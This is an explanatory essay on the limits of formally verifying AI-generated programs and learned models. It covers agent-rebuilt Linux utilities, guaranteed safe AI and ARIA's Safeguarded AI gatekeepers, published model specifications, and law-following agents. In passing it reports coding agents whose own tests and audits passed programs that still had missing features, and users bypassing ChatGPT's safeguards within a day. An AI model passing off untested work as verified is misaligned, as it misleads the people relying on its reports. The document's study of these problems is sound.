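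Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, tested the approach on larger programs. They had Claude Code rebuild ten Linux utilities, some with more than 10,000 lines of code, using the manuals as the specification. They did not let the agents look at the existing programs or run them. They then ran the old and new versions on random input and found 19 distinct bugs that caused a crash or hang in the versions written by people, compared with 5 in the new ones.

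The count doesn't measure whether a program does what its manual describes, and some of the new versions were sturdier because they did less. The new command shell, dash, avoids one crash by rejecting an unusual construction that the old one tries to process. The new file-transfer program avoids another by silently dropping accented letters and other non-ASCII characters typed at its prompt. Its manual doesn't mention character encoding, so by the study's definition dropping them doesn't count as an error.

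The manuals also specified the programs less well than they had seemed to. Shafique and colleagues found one manual that contradicted itself, test suites that required undocumented behaviour, and original programs that didn't behave as their manuals described. When the documents didn't settle a question, a person could run the original program and decide whether the new one should do the same, so the old code served as the specification on those points.

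Programs that passed the agents' own tests still had missing or broken features. The new version of less, a program for paging through text, accepted eleven options that had no effect. It had passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests and four rounds of audit by other agents, partly because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. The new version of make, which builds software from source code, passed all the tests that agents had written for it and more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered the missing features when they used it on the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and repairing them took about another week. Agents had derived both the program and its tests from the same manual, so a feature they overlooked in one was likely to be missing from the other. A proof that the program met a specification with the same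 omissions would also have succeeded.

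## AI models whose behaviour is learned rather than written

The coding agents that rebuilt Linux utilities wrote programs that people could read, run and repair. Nobody wrote the agents' own behaviour in that way. A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose constants, called weights, come from training on examples. Three weights are enough to show the difference. Suppose the bank adds a check for stolen cards to its cash machines:

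```
score = w1 * amount + w2 * abroad + b
if score > 0:
    refuse()
```

Here `abroad` is 1 if the customer is in another country and 0 otherwise. A training program goes through past withdrawals and adjusts `w1`, `w2` and `b` until the check separates the fraudulent ones from the rest as well as it can. If it sets them to 0.01, 2 and −4, the machine refuses amounts above 400 euros at home and above 200 abroad. If training on next year's data changes only `b`, to −3, the limits fall to 300 and 100. The program's text is the same in both years, and nobody chose any of these limits.

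Anyone can work out the rule from three weights, but the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 models has 7 billion. Andrej Karpathy's program llama2.c runs these models with about 700 lines of C. A proof about those lines could show that the computer multiplies and adds the weights correctly, but it would hold equally for a model that gives sound medical advice and one that gives dangerous advice. Changing the weights changes the program's behaviour without changing its text, as changing the bank's file of overdraft limits did. But each entry in that file has a meaning of its own, which a single weight usually lacks.

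People also train models for tasks they don't know how to specify. For example, nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Narrower properties can sometimes be proved. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues examined 45 small networks designed to advise pilots on avoiding collisions, each with 300 units. For 42 of them, they proved that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Such proofs get harder as networks grow, because each unit can be on or off, so each added unit may double the number of combinations to consider. Language models are hard to verify because of their size, and also because no one has a condition for "dangerous advice" comparable to the one for "straight ahead", which involves only a few numbers.

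Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, points out that learned and written rules raise similar doubts. The examples used to train a model may not represent the cases it will be applied to, and the author of written rules may have left out relevant facts or formalised them incorrectly. Neither problem is purely technical. If the bank trained its check on data from a year when few customers travelled, the weight on `abroad` may be badly wrong even if the training program worked correctly.

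### Proofs about the system around the model

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, accept that the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify, but they expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will mostly not be neural networks. Neural networks would discover useful knowledge, and AI tools would turn that knowledge into ordinary code with a proof attached. Hardware would not run code without such a proof, and a machine that makes DNA would not operate without a proof of safety. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI. Compliance would be guaranteed "not by fear of sanctions from a court" but by making violations physically impossible. This is the most ambitious form of the claim that people must control software through formal languages.

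*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

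Developers can apply this by putting a verified program between the trained model and the world. For example, in an insulin pump where a neural network proposes each dose, the verified program releases a dose only if it can show that the patient's blood sugar will stay at or above 4 millimoles per litre. Its world model assumes that one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by at most 2. For a patient at 9, the program releases two units, which leave at least 5, but blocks three, which could leave 3. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it stays valid if the manufacturer retrains the network.

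Then the patient goes for a run, which strengthens the effect of insulin, so each unit lowers blood sugar by 3. Two units now take the patient from 9 to 3, although the proof was valid. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to overestimate harmful effects where feasible. A program designed for a fall of up to 3 per unit would have released only one unit. But on a day without exercise, that dose would leave the patient at 7 when 5 was safe. A program that blocked every dose, like the cash machine that refuses everyone, would break no rule unless the rules included an upper limit on blood sugar.

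Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone is inadequate for dangerous systems. They note that OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. They also give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, which could suggest that it probably fails less than once per million miles. The test is weaker evidence than that, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million without a failure. The test would have to cover three million miles to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. Even then, the result might not last, because other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

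A proof depends on the same assumption about other drivers, but within its model it also covers the rare cases that an attacker would look for.

### Modelling a body, a molecule or a network

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the world model to cover all future effects that bear on the safety specification. Krentsel and colleagues' argument about the model gap implies that nobody can certify that a model does this for an open and changing world. Dalrymple and colleagues partly allow for the difficulty by letting the verifier use many world models at once. For example, the pump's program could check each dose against a range of responses to insulin, which protects the patient as long as the true response lies within the range.

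Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that most of the threats people worry about involve systems too complex to model and measure with the necessary precision. To prove that an unfamiliar molecule is harmless, for example, the designers of the DNA machine would need a reliable model of what the molecule does in a human body. They could more easily prove that the machine makes nothing on a list of known dangerous sequences, but that is a much weaker guarantee. Dickson also doubted that people elsewhere could easily rely on such proofs, because somebody would have to keep inspecting the physical machine to confirm that it still matched the one in the proof.

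In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, though he accepts that a program for noughts and crosses can be completely verified. He holds that where humanity's survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Demanding complete safety is reasonable when nobody could recover from a failure, but it is the wrong test for the insulin pump, where a check that stops most overdoses is worth having.

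Specifying computer security requires less physics, because the specification concerns data inside a machine whose designers know its rules. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, though an intruder with a stolen password would satisfy that specification. The assumptions behind a digital test can also be false. Krentsel and colleagues observe that the test environment was wrongly assumed to be isolated in evaluation incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that became public in July 2026.

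### What the British programme had delivered by 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put these ideas into practice, backing the effort with 59 million pounds, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The original 2024 plan was to use advanced AI for tasks such as running an energy grid, with mathematical guarantees of safety. Its designers hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper", much like the program in the pump.

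ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have most of the abilities the programme had meant to pay specialists to develop. ARIA therefore cancelled the machine-learning part. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the 18 million pounds set aside for that part went to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

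The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. In late 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. The idea has a precedent in HACMS, an American military project in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. A firewall's specification is far easier to write than one for a drug's effects because it concerns packets of data.

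By mid-2026 ARIA had not reported any deployed system with the kind of guarantee it originally wanted. One of its teams, working on pharmaceutical supply chains, had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and chosen promising applications. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call it a failure, but its shift from energy grids to firewalls is what one would expect if the physical world is the main difficulty.

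The revised plan includes proofs about networks that control equipment directly. Searching a network's weights for a proof may be hopeless, so researchers look for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. If a network controls the heating in a building, the certificate could be the distance between the actual temperature and a target of 20 degrees. Suppose a checker confirms that, from every temperature in the model, the network's next setting reduces this distance by at least a tenth. A room that starts 10 degrees too cold must then be within one degree of the target after 22 steps. An AI system can search for the certificate, and people need to trust only the checker and the model of the building.

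Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so ARIA is also funding tools that help people examine both. The plan also includes monitoring whether observations still fit the world model. The insulin pump could detect that blood sugar was falling by 3 per unit and stop dosing, although by then the patient would have received the first dose.

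### Intended conduct in plain English

The companies that build language models mostly describe the conduct they want in ordinary language. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. It ranks OpenAI's rules above the instructions of a business using the model, and the business's instructions above those of its customers. It also contains many examples of good and bad answers. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and a much longer one in January 2026. The later text mostly explains what Anthropic wants and why, and leaves the model to weigh the considerations. It also includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons capable of causing mass casualties.

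Both texts influence behaviour through training, rather than being executed like source code. In a method that Anthropic described in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written principle. It later compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle. The developers train the model on the results. The wording therefore influences behaviour through many judgments about examples, which shape the model's weights. Even a clear sentence can have too little effect. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of the Model Spec that its public models did not yet fully reflect the document.

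In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured how closely AI models follow their developers' published guidelines. They took more than 100 statements from the guidelines, generated questions to test each one, and had AI models judge the answers. Across 16 models from six developers, they found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. The judges included the developers' own models, so a model could fail a test judged by another model from the same company.

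Some of these failures may come from the specifications themselves. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve leading models requests in which two legitimate values conflicted. For example, profit conflicts with fairness when a shop owner asks how to charge different prices in rich and poor districts. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. Their disagreement often pointed to a contradiction in a specification or a principle open to several readings. The models in both studies are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow their specifications more closely, but better training would not settle what a contradictory specification requires.

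A measured rate of adherence also depends on how the judge interprets the text. Two careful readers can disagree about whether an answer was "respectful" and so measure different rates for the same model. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, compare this with the interpretation of statutes. They had a panel of models apply principles to 5,000 scenarios based on real conversations. Rewriting ambiguous principles made the panel's judgments more consistent, as did giving it rules of interpretation like those courts use. They note that courts publish their interpretations, which can be appealed, while AI training has no comparable safeguard.

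English has an advantage over a formula in cases the author didn't foresee. A model told to protect walkers from traffic could let an electric wheelchair into the park, as a warden would, while the automatic gate could not. But the warden answers to a park authority and a court, whereas the company that writes a model's specification usually also trains the model and decides whether the result is good enough.

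### Instructions that borrow from law

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, compares programming, legal and plain language as ways of telling AI what to do. He considers how consistently the recipient will interpret an instruction and how much background knowledge the interpretation can draw on. Nay believes legal language best balances the two, but he presents this as a diagram and doesn't measure either.

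His example is an imaginary AI adviser that invests a client's savings.

| The client's instruction | What the adviser does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise my expected wealth at retirement | Takes very large risks | The client may end up without enough to live on |
| Maximise the probability of a comfortable minimum | Builds up holdings that look valuable on paper | Selling them would make their price collapse |
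| The same, "and serve as a fiduciary to me" | Nay expects it to avoid strategies like these | Untested |

The first instruction fails because the option with the highest average payoff can still be likely to leave the client with nothing. A one-in-ten chance of 20 million euros has an expected value of 2 million, which beats a certain million, but nine clients in ten would get nothing. The second instruction corrects that mistake and exposes another. A fiduciary is someone legally required to act in another person's interests, such as a trustee or a lawyer. Courts have judged the conduct of many fiduciaries, so the word refers the adviser to cases that the client would never think to list.

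Nay adds that machines reverse the usual pattern, in which rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply. Most of the work of teaching a model a standard would happen during training, and the model could then apply it to new situations with little further work. This makes it easier to guess what a court would decide, but the guess has no more authority than before. Nay also sees a benefit in courts having the final say, since judges regularly decide disputes about technical matters they don't fully understand.

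To test whether models understand the standard, Nay narrowed more than 18,000 American court opinions that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty to just over 500. A language model divided each case into steps, recording the situation, what somebody did, and whether the court viewed the action favourably. The same model or others then predicted the court's view from the situation and the action. OpenAI's newest model at that point was right 78 per cent of the time, its predecessor 73 per cent, and a small 2020 model only 27 per cent. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50 per cent. The small model could score lower because it could also answer "unsure", which was never correct.

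Nay calls these results provisional. Another weakness is that the model with the highest score had also written the descriptions and the answers. Some descriptions give the answer away. In one, a bank "failed to monitor the Plan's investments", and a model needs to know little law to guess that the court disapproved. Today's models would surely score higher, but a high score would only show that a model can predict judgments, which a dishonest trustee can often do too.

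Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter (2025) go further in *Law-Following AI*. They worry about AI agents that would break the law whenever the person in charge told them to, and propose that developers design agents to refuse. They also propose that the law place duties on the agents themselves, without necessarily giving them rights. They consider this especially important for agents that exercise government power. In the Robodebt scheme, such an agent would have refused to average people's incomes if it shared the government lawyers' reading of the statute. But the officials had the same advice and ignored it, so its refusal would have helped only if they couldn't replace or retrain it.

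An agent that follows the law also needs to know what the law is. An agent planning a lorry driver's week can't find out from Article 6(1) which week a Sunday-night drive belongs to. It could avoid the problem by choosing a schedule that is lawful on either reading, but the haulier would lose some driving time, much as the cautious pump left its patient with higher blood sugar. Under other laws, there may be no course of action that satisfies every plausible reading.

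### A guard dog with a contract

Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes writing rules for AI in a formal language. He argues that people can govern a system without understanding its reasoning, by stating what it must, may and must not do and checking whether it complied. He uses Wolfram Language because it can manipulate an obligation as an expression without treating it as already fulfilled, and it has built-in data about places and objects.

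The main example is Fluffy, an imaginary robot guard dog. Its contract obliges it to stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of the home at night and to stay within 200 metres itself, and permits it to use a taser. The first obligation becomes, in simplified form:

```
If[distance <= 100 && time == "Night",
   Obligation[Fluffy, "Stop", person],
   NoObligation[Fluffy, "Stop", person]]
```

The rule produces an obligation to stop a person who is 80 metres away at night, but none for someone at 150 metres. After an incident, anyone can read which rules applied and on what facts. Since the contract and the program are the same text, no developer has to translate one into the other. According to Wiles, the remaining gaps are between the English intention and the formal text, and between the formal conclusion and the robot's physical action.

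His own example shows how easily a formal rule can differ from the English contract it is meant to express. Read literally, the rule also obliges Fluffy to stop the owner coming home at night. The English permits the taser without conditions, while the formal rule permits it only if an unspecified `condition` is true. That condition may well be sensible, but somebody still has to define it.

Wiles also asked the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to translate four English rules. Three of the translations ran and looked right but encoded the wrong rule, which he noticed only when preparing the 2026 paper. One rule required a satellite to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The translation measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would count as zero kilometres away. Current models would probably do better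 on these four sentences, but their translations would still need checking, because Wiles missed the errors even though he knew the formal language and was looking for mistakes.

A learned component also supplies some of the facts that the rules depend on. In Wiles's demonstration, software that detects faces in a camera image identifies the intruder. If it misses a burglar in a balaclava, the system never applies the rule about intruders, even though the rule is written correctly.

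Wiles acknowledges that the rules determine what Fluffy should do but don't make Fluffy do it. If a neural network controls the motors and receives the conclusion `NoPermission[Fluffy, "UseTaser"]` only as an input, its weights determine whether Fluffy fires the taser. The rule can prevent the shot only if a separate circuit cuts power to the taser whenever permission is missing. Such a circuit can't make Fluffy carry out its duty to stop an intruder, because that takes a series of skilled movements that the network has to produce.
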